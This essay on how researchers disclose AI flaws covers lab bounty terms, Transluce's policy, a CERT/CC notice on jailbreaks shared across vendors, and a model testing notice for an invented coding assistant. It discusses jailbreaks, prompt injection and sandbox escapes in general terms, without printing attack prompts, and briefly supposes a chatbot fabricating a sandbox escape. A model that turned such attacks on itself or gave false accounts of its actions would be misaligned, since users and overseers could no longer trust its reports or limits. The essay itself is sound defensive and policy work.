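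OpenAI's policy on CVE records asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability while the company works on a fix. In return, OpenAI keeps the report confidential, except from relevant partners. Once it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", it agrees a disclosure timeline with the researcher, but the policy sets no deadline. The policy excludes jailbreaks and directs people who find them to other channels. It therefore gives them no timetable to follow and no public record to cite, though the exclusion doesn't forbid them to publish.

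OpenAI generally assigns CVE records only to security flaws in software it distributes, so even a serious flaw on its own servers may not get one. An escape from ChatGPT's sandbox would probably count as a server flaw, and the public might then learn of it only if OpenAI or the researcher published it.

In November 2024, Figueroa wrote on the blog of 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, that 0DIN publishes nothing about a submitted vulnerability until it has reported it to the developer and received "clear, written consent". A developer could therefore block a post by not answering. Figueroa was describing 0DIN's own posts, so a researcher who wants to publish elsewhere would need to check the submission terms.

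| Programme | Does it cover jailbreaks? | What may the researcher publish, and when? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty | No; reports go by email | Security flaws, after written confirmation |
| Anthropic, private model safety bounty | Yes | Depends on the tester's agreement |
| OpenAI, CVE policy | No | Security flaws, on an agreed timeline after a fix or mitigation |
| OpenAI, private biology bounty of April 2026 | Yes | A non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
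| 0DIN | Yes | Posts on 0DIN's blog need the developer's written consent |

A safety researcher outside the private programmes thus has few explicit duties to keep findings quiet, but also little explicit permission. If someone using an ordinary account finds that a model writes different job references for men and women, none of the terms in the table bind them, but the lab could still object that the testing broke its usage policy.

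### Transluce's policy and the AEF-1 standard

Some evaluators have written their own rules instead of relying on each lab's. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that tests AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026.

To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible, be widely agreed to be undesirable, and give malicious people meaningful help in causing near-term harm. It must also have a specific, feasible fix. This definition covers ordinary security flaws and a small minority of weak safeguards, such as those that universal jailbreaks defeat. Transluce generally tells the developer first, then publishes within 60 days unless it and the developer agree to wait and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have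 the same flaw.

For behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable period, and whether secrecy would help the public. If knowing about a flaw would help people choose a safer product and wouldn't help attackers much, Transluce has little reason to wait.

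This is a better dividing line than the one labs use, because it depends on whether keeping a finding secret would protect anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude jailbreaks from their public security programmes, whereas Transluce treats the most dangerous ones like security flaws. Transluce's definition has a weakness, though, because it requires a specific fix, which a lab may not have for a universal jailbreak until it has rebuilt a safeguard.

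Transluce wrote the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations, published in 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists Transluce, METR, RAND and SecureBio among the forum's founding members and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026), evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Under Requirement 5.4, they must also publish and follow a disclosure policy.

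Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to be assessed. That access often comes with a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that such contracts may include non-disclosure agreements and rules on evaluators' notes, but warns that too much control by the developer could undermine an assessment's independence. Transluce exempts such binding agreements from its policy and promises only to follow the policy's spirit within them. Contracts may therefore restrict disclosure most for the evaluators with the deepest access.

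### One report for every affected developer

A jailbreak often works on more than one company's model. Ruth Appel of Stanford explains in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (Stanford HAI, 2025) that models trained on similar data or built in similar ways can share flaws. Yet each lab's disclosure rules mainly cover its own products.

In 2025 Longpre and Appel summarized a proposal by 34 authors for dealing with this. It has three parts:

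- **A standard flaw report.** It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. For bad outputs, it would also state how often they appear in response to relevant prompts.
- **Broader bounties.** Developers would accept safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws, and let people report anonymously while still discussing the repair.
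- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** It would receive reports and send them to everyone who needs to act, including model developers, data providers and the sites that host models.

The frequency figures would suit the job-reference study. The centre would help most with shared jailbreaks, because a researcher often can't tell which products contain a given model.

Some of the same people have since built the reporting form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting flaws. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organizations and only three allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

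The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It produces a machine-readable file and suggests who should receive it. At the start, the form asks whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If so, it refers the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

### Does a coordination centre exist yet?

As of late 2026, no organization appears to do everything the proposal asked of the centre. Stanford HAI had described the proposed centre as a public clearinghouse that would track developers' repairs. FLARE-AI can't do this because it only passes reports on and doesn't store them centrally. When it opened on 1 July as a demonstration, it delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to take them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

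CERT/CC comes closest, though it handles flaws in all kinds of software and developers don't have to respond to it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for handling vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's staff review incoming reports and, if they think it's warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a notice.

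The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, launched in July 2026, shares software vulnerabilities that people have found using AI, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. It would cover a flaw that AI finds in a water company's software, but probably not a prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave.

### A jailbreak that works on three models

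Suppose a tester joins one lab's private biology bounty and signs an agreement to keep all findings confidential. The tester finds a prompt that defeats the lab's safeguard, then tries it on two rivals' chatbots, where it also works.

Trying the prompt on a rival's chatbot may already have caused trouble. The first lab's permission doesn't cover its rivals' products, and the rivals' terms may forbid jailbreaking. The test also puts a confidential finding on a rival's servers, which the first lab could call a disclosure. The tester would have been safer asking first.

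The tester should now report the prompt to the first lab and ask in writing for permission to warn the others. They may not need that permission if the agreement covers only the lab's model, rather than everything learned during the programme. Confidentiality agreements also often exempt information that a person already had, so a tester who can prove they found the prompt before joining may be free to report it. Labs could remove most of the doubt by copying Anthropic's public promise about other companies' services into their private agreements.

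If the lab agrees, the tester can write to each rival or send one report to CERT/CC. Getting permission first matters because CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, and the tester may not be able to stop publication.

CERT/CC handled a similar case, though with no publicly known confidentiality agreement. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers one jailbreak that affected eight services and another that affected seven. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the notice on 25 April, so most of the companies had 50 days' warning but X had 17. The notice describes the general approach but does not include the prompts.

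It's harder to tell what the companies did with the warning. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but its notice includes a statement from only one of the seven, DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". Its entry for one of the two jailbreaks reads "Not Affected", although the notice lists its service as affected by both. The case shows that one organization can warn many labs at once, but it's weak evidence that the warning led to repairs.

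If the lab refuses to let the tester warn its rivals, the tester has poor options, such as asking the lab to warn them itself, hiring a lawyer to argue about the agreement, or waiting for someone else to find the same prompt. Until the rivals learn of the flaw, they can't fix it. Disclose.io argued in *Policy Pulse* (2026) that universal jailbreaks are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". When a confidentiality agreement with one vendor has no exception for warning others, that coordination depends on the vendor's willingness to help its competitors.

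### How long should a researcher wait?

The best reason to delay publication is that anyone who reads a jailbreak can use it, and a lasting fix takes time. The risk is greater when models from several labs share a flaw, because publishing as soon as one lab has fixed it lets attackers use the same prompt on models that are still vulnerable. For models that people can download and run themselves, a fix may never reach the existing copies, so Transluce may withhold some details permanently.

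But secrecy also protects vendors that don't act. AWS left a route out of its sandbox open for months after BeyondTrust reported it privately, and took further steps around the time BeyondTrust published. Google reportedly reopened a finding about Antigravity after Mindgard published it. Publication seems to have helped in both cases, though it may not have been the only cause. It also lets customers protect themselves while they wait for a fix.

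Filippo Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, makes a newer argument for publishing early. He says in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that embargoes matter much less now that attackers can use AI to find the same flaws. Emily Fox of the software company Red Hat disagrees, arguing in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) that AI's speed can't replace a process built on people and trust.

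Valsorda's argument was about software flaws, and it is weaker for the most dangerous jailbreaks. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, which suggests that such prompts are still hard to find. Publishing one could give attackers a prompt they couldn't easily find themselves.

Researchers don't have to publish everything at once. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse and to report the uncertainty and limits of their results. For the jailbreak on three models, a researcher could announce after a set period that the safeguards failed and how often, but keep the prompt private until all three labs have fixed the flaw. The job-reference study has no dangerous prompt to hide and probably no quick fix to wait for, so a long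 delay would mainly keep employers from learning that the model's references are biased.

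## What should a clear notice say?

Someone who starts exploring a coding assistant's sandbox may spend only a few seconds reading its rules. A lab could show that person a short notice, but there is little direct evidence on what it should contain. The closest evidence comes from studies of bug bounty rules, which also define what outsiders may test.

### What testers look for in the rules

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked bounty hunters what matters to them. In a first survey, 56 hunters listed everything they considered. The researchers reduced the answers to 54 factors, had 159 hunters rate them in a second survey, and interviewed 24 people.

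When choosing a programme, bug hunters cared most about scope, ahead of money. The researchers turned the hunters' ratings into a score for each factor. Scope scored 0.156 and reward 0.120, which gives an estimated chance of about 57% that a hunter prefers scope to reward (0.156 / (0.156 + 0.120)). The lead is modest and partly reflects a wish for more places to find bugs. Fifteen interviewees preferred larger scopes.

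Bug hunters ranked unclear scope third among 16 challenges, behind slow responses and disappointing responses. Ten interviewees recalled being frustrated by scopes that were vague or out of date. Two said they might leave a possible bug unreported to avoid an argument about scope, so a lab with unclear rules can lose reports it wants.

Only four of the 56 hunters thought to list a legal safe harbor as a reason to choose a programme, but the larger group ranked it fifth of 15 factors. Six interviewees wouldn't consider a programme without one. Hunters ranked legal threats near the bottom of their list of challenges, but the surveys reached people who already hunt for bounties, so they probably missed those whom legal worries had kept away. Amit Elazari, who campaigned for standard safe-harbor wording, helped conduct the research.

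Walshe's *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes* measured the length and readability of 1,243 policies from bounty platforms and 555 from organizations that ran their own programmes, all collected in April 2022. The median length was 1,019 words for platform policies and 234 for the others. The median score on the Flesch reading scale, where higher scores mean easier text, was about 36, which usually indicates university-level reading.

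Walshe also reviews a study of 111 HackerOne programmes by Laszka and colleagues, which found that programmes with more comprehensive rules did better on average. The study couldn't show that the rules caused the success, but it is a reason to keep the details available to people who want them when shortening the text.

Users can't assume that one AI company's rules match another's. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and they disagreed about which flaws were in scope. Prompt injection was in scope in ten policies and out of scope in four; for harmful or insecure output, the counts were ten and twelve.

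Vendors agreed much more when they described what an attacker achieves, such as getting into another customer's data. Piao and colleagues found that 91% of the flaws defined this way were in scope. A notice for ordinary users should therefore describe actions and results, and not rely on the names of attacks. One policy in the study prohibits any action that "could potentially harm our LLM systems", so a user can't tell whether installing a package is allowed.

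### A model notice

The notice below is an illustration for Quillback, an invented coding assistant that runs code in a cloud sandbox. No lab has published or approved the notice.

> **Exploring Quillback (version 1, 5 December 2026)** You may explore your own sandbox, but if you see someone else's files, names or messages, stop, don't save or share them, press Report, and tell us what you did. You may list the sandbox's files, install packages with the built-in installer, and ask Quillback for its hidden instructions in any words you like, all without reporting it. You may also read the sandbox's environment variables, but if you find a password or key that isn't yours, report it and don't use it. You may plant instructions for your own Quillback agent to read, using only accounts and data that you own. Tell us if the agent then does something without the approval it should have asked for.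 Don't scan our internal network unless we agree in writing, and don't test another company's connector unless that company agrees. Don't try to reach another customer's data. If you want to test whether we keep customers apart, ask us for a pair of test accounts. You may do anything else that affects only your own sandbox, accounts and data. Otherwise, ask first. This notice doesn't cover attempts to get dangerous answers, such as instructions for making weapons. Apply to our tester programme for those. The same limits apply to any AI agent working for you. Stop as soon as you see that a limit has failed, and report it the same day. You don't need to prove how serious it is, and a person will reply within three working days. We authorize what this notice permits, and we won't take legal action or close your account over it, or over an honest mistake. Our filters may still block a request.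 If other people are at risk, we may pause your access while a person looks into it, and you can appeal to an outside reviewer. If someone else complains about testing we permitted, we'll confirm in writing that you followed this notice. This notice overrides our terms of service and usage policy for the acts it permits. We'll show you any new limit in Quillback before it applies, and the version in force when you ran a test will always apply to that test.

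The opening paragraph is under 40 words because most people barely look at terms. A user who reads only that paragraph still knows what to do if they see a stranger's files, which is when a mistake could hurt someone else.

### Why each act belongs where it does

A clear notice should classify each act by the harm it could do to other people and by who has the power to permit it. The user's skill or job title doesn't matter.

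| Act | Group | Likely harm if it goes wrong | Who can permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing sandbox files | Free | Almost none | The lab |
| Installing packages | Free | A bad package damages the user's own sandbox | The lab |
| Asking for hidden instructions | Free | The lab loses some secrecy | The lab, if it wrote them |
| Reading environment variables | Free, but report | A misplaced key opens another system | The lab, for reading; the key's owner, for using it |
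| Injecting prompts into one's own agent | Free, but report | The agent leaks or deletes the user's data | The lab and the user |
| Scanning the internal network | Ask first | Other customers lose service or privacy | The lab and any company that hosts its machines |
| Testing a third party's connector | Ask first | The other company's customers are affected | The other company |
| Reaching another customer's data | Forbidden | A stranger loses privacy | Not the lab alone |

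Listing files is the easiest case, since the sandbox exists to hold them. Installing a package is a little riskier because it can contain malicious code that runs during installation. The sandbox should confine the damage, and the user could do the same damage by writing a bad program. The permission covers only the built-in installer, so it doesn't cover looking for other ways onto the internet.

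Labs may resist letting people ask for hidden instructions, because competitors could copy them and users who know them may find it easier to get around them. But Microsoft already doesn't count extracting its assistant's instructions as a vulnerability, and a lab that can't reliably keep instructions secret shouldn't store passwords in them. The permission would have to be narrower for a product like custom ChatGPT, where people outside the lab write some of the instructions.

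Environment variables are named settings that a computer passes to its programs. Most aren't sensitive, but developers sometimes put passwords and access keys there. One short command usually prints all of them, so a user can't check for a key without reading it. The notice therefore permits reading the variables but forbids using any password or key found there. Finisterre's dispute with DJI shows why. He found keys that opened cloud storage, and the dispute grew out of what he saw inside.

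Users who test prompt injection on themselves mostly risk their own data. But an agent with access to connected services could also email a stranger or edit a shared file, so the notice limits the test to accounts and data the user owns.

The notice also has to specify which results are worth reporting. In a post earlier in 2026, GitHub listed prompt injection through content "the user chose to feed to an AI tool" among the risks that users are responsible for, but still wanted reports of ways to bypass a real security control. Quillback's notice similarly calls for reports of actions that skipped an approval step, but not of every odd reply.

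A network scan sends requests to many machines to see which ones answer. It can disrupt a fragile system, and it may reach machines that serve other customers, so a scan is not allowed until the lab approves it. Although forbidding all scans would be simpler, the lab can make one reasonably safe by agreeing on a time and a limit, or by providing a copy of the network.

A lab's permission wouldn't remove the harm of a researcher seeing another customer's files, because that customer gave them to the lab only for storage. A researcher who tests only between their own two accounts may still receive a stranger's file. A lab could reduce that risk by putting a pair of test accounts on a machine that holds no real customer data.

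### Promises that make the list usable

A user could follow the list and still lose their account if the lab's other rules contradict it. OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, contain broad bans that could cover acts in the first two groups. The notice therefore has to override those rules, but only for the acts it permits, so that they still apply to someone who uses Quillback to write ransomware.

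Quillback's reporting rule deliberately departs from normal bounty practice by letting users stop with one screen of evidence. GitHub, for example, asks researchers for a working proof of concept and a demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. That is reasonable for someone who wants to be paid, but it's bad advice for a user who has just opened a stranger's invoice, because proving the impact would mean opening more of them.

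The promise about accounts gives a user time to explain, and it leaves the filters on. It would probably be the hardest promise to get a lab's lawyers to approve. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that many companies' legal teams were risk-averse, and that several companies had said they wouldn't change their practices until the government made them. A lab in that position could start with the acts in the first group, where it has the least to lose.

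### Would attackers hide behind it?

An attacker could list files, read settings and practise prompt injection, then cite the notice as a defence. The first two give the attacker almost nothing, since any account holder can already do them. Allowing people to practise prompt injection does add a risk, because someone could refine an attack on their own agent without losing the account, then use it on other people.

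Klyman and colleagues address a broader version of this worry. They argue that testing adds no safety risk, because adversaries will find the flaws anyway and because safe harbors protect only research done under strict good-faith rules. The second reason is stronger than the first. Testing can cause harm, as a badly planned network scan would, and an easier route to a flaw may bring in people who wouldn't have found it otherwise.

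A safe harbor can deal with much of the problem by attaching conditions to the protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. These would protect auditors only if they followed established best practices, and would have to avoid a liability gap, which presumably means that nobody is held responsible for harm. The proposal is mainly about professionals with deep access to a company's private information, so it doesn't directly apply to someone typing commands into a chatbot.

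But its conditions can apply to ordinary users in a simpler form. The notice's short list of limits replaces professional best practices, and the lab can check afterwards whether a user kept to those limits. For example, the lab could see in its logs that a user found a key and then tried it on another system. An attacker who practises on one account and uses another to attack someone loses protection for the attack.

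Checking afterwards can't undo a leak, so acts that could hurt strangers need permission beforehand or aren't allowed at all, and the lab can pause an account at once when others are at risk. The outside reviewer protects users, because a lab embarrassed by a finding could otherwise decide that the person who reported it had acted in bad faith.

### Keeping the notice up to date

Detailed rules go out of date quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes to the policies of 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025, and more than 57% of them concerned scope or which flaws were eligible. Operators told Walshe that companies writing a new policy sometimes copy an old one from elsewhere, including parts that no longer make sense.

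Quillback's notice is less likely to go out of date because it leaves out version numbers, file paths and network addresses. A rule against reaching another customer's data will still apply under a new operating system. The line about the built-in installer is more likely to need revising, since an update could remove the installer or change what it can reach.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. The same approach would suit notices. A lab could attach a small automatic test to each factual line of its notice and run the tests with every release. If the installer started reaching parts of the network it shouldn't, the lab would hold the release until someone had fixed either the installer or the notice.

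Changes to permissions need more care than changes to facts. If a permission lapsed silently, a user who followed last month's notice would break a rule they had no reason to know about. Quillback's makers must therefore show users a new limit before enforcing it. They judge each test by the version of the notice in force when the test was run, even if the user hadn't reported it before the notice changed.

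### Would it bring a flood of reports?

Labs have good reason to worry about the volume of reports. GitHub wrote that AI tools had helped bring more people into security research, but that it had also seen a sharp rise in reports that showed no real security impact. Some described attacks that did not hold up when examined, and others covered findings that GitHub already listed publicly as ineligible. It said that some companies had shut down their programmes.

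GitHub (2026) has run a restructured bounty since 27 July. The public programme pays a fixed $10,000 for a critical flaw and $250 for a low-severity one. An invitation-only programme pays at least $30,000 and $1,000 for the same levels. Researchers can qualify for it with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers to the public programme can send up to four reports while they build a record on HackerOne.

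Apple confirmed to the *Financial Times* that it had limited how many security reports each user could submit, according to *Apple begrenzt Bugreports* (Chris, 2026). AI tools were finding real flaws faster but also producing many false or poorly supported reports, and people still had to check every report. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes the limit as a cap on open reports, which would let researchers submit more as Apple closed old ones.

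A cap also holds up good reports. In TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026), researchers at the security company Bynario blamed Apple's new policy for delaying their reports of dozens of vulnerabilities. This is their own account, but a company that finds many real flaws at once does reach a fixed limit as quickly as someone pasting in unchecked AI output. GitHub's limit is better targeted because it applies to people without a track record, though a newcomer with five real findings would still have to wait.

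Neither company blamed the flood of reports on clear permissions. Both paid bounties, so people had a reason to send weak reports in the hope that one would succeed. Quillback's notice offers no payment and tells users not to report the most common harmless discoveries. It would probably prevent some bad reports, such as those announcing that the sandbox contains files. It wouldn't prevent all of them, since GitHub kept receiving findings that its own list had ruled out.

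The design of the Report button could help more than the wording. If the button attached a record of the session, with the user's consent, software could check whether the reported command had run and what it returned. If the chatbot had made up an escape from its sandbox, there would be no matching record. Staff would still need to judge the remaining reports, but they could start with those in which someone else's data appeared.

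Those urgent reports should go to a separate queue with no cap and no reward. A user who accidentally finds a stranger's invoice has no track record and may never report anything again. A bounty, with its proof requirements and limits for newcomers, can remain for people who want to be paid. GitHub's rule for AI-assisted work also seems right for that group. It lets researchers use any tool but requires them to verify the result before submitting it.

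### When the lab doesn't own the system

Quillback's notice can't authorize tests of other companies' systems, and Walshe notes that a safe harbor does little to protect researchers from legal action by those companies.

Users may struggle to respect that limit because they often can't see where one company's system ends. One bug hunter interviewed by Akgul and colleagues complained that testing a permitted target sent traffic to others that were off limits. This is more likely with an AI agent, because one request may pass through the lab's servers, a cloud host and two connectors. Telling users to stay within the lab's systems doesn't help much if the product doesn't show which systems are the lab's.

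Quillback's makers could label each connector with its owner and link to that owner's testing rules. Piao and colleagues similarly recommend that companies building on someone else's model disclose which AI services they use and direct researchers to those providers' policies. Quillback's makers could also ask their cloud host in advance what testing it accepts, so that a user who wants to scan the network doesn't have to ask the host separately. Finally, they could run a dummy mail service with invented messages. Users could then test, without involving an outside company, whether a planted instruction makes the agent leak an email.

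Some tests will still need the real service, and for those the user has to get permission from its owner. If the owner refuses or doesn't reply, the test is off limits, even if it might have found a serious flaw. That is a loss for research, but a lab that told users they could run the test anyway would expose them to a risk it couldn't remove.

The condition about a liability gap applies here. The lab can waive its own right to sue, but it shouldn't suggest that the user has no responsibility to anyone else. If a test damages another company's service, that company should still be able to seek compensation from whoever was at fault. That might be the user, if they ignored a label on the connector, or the lab, if its product sent the traffic somewhere the user couldn't see.
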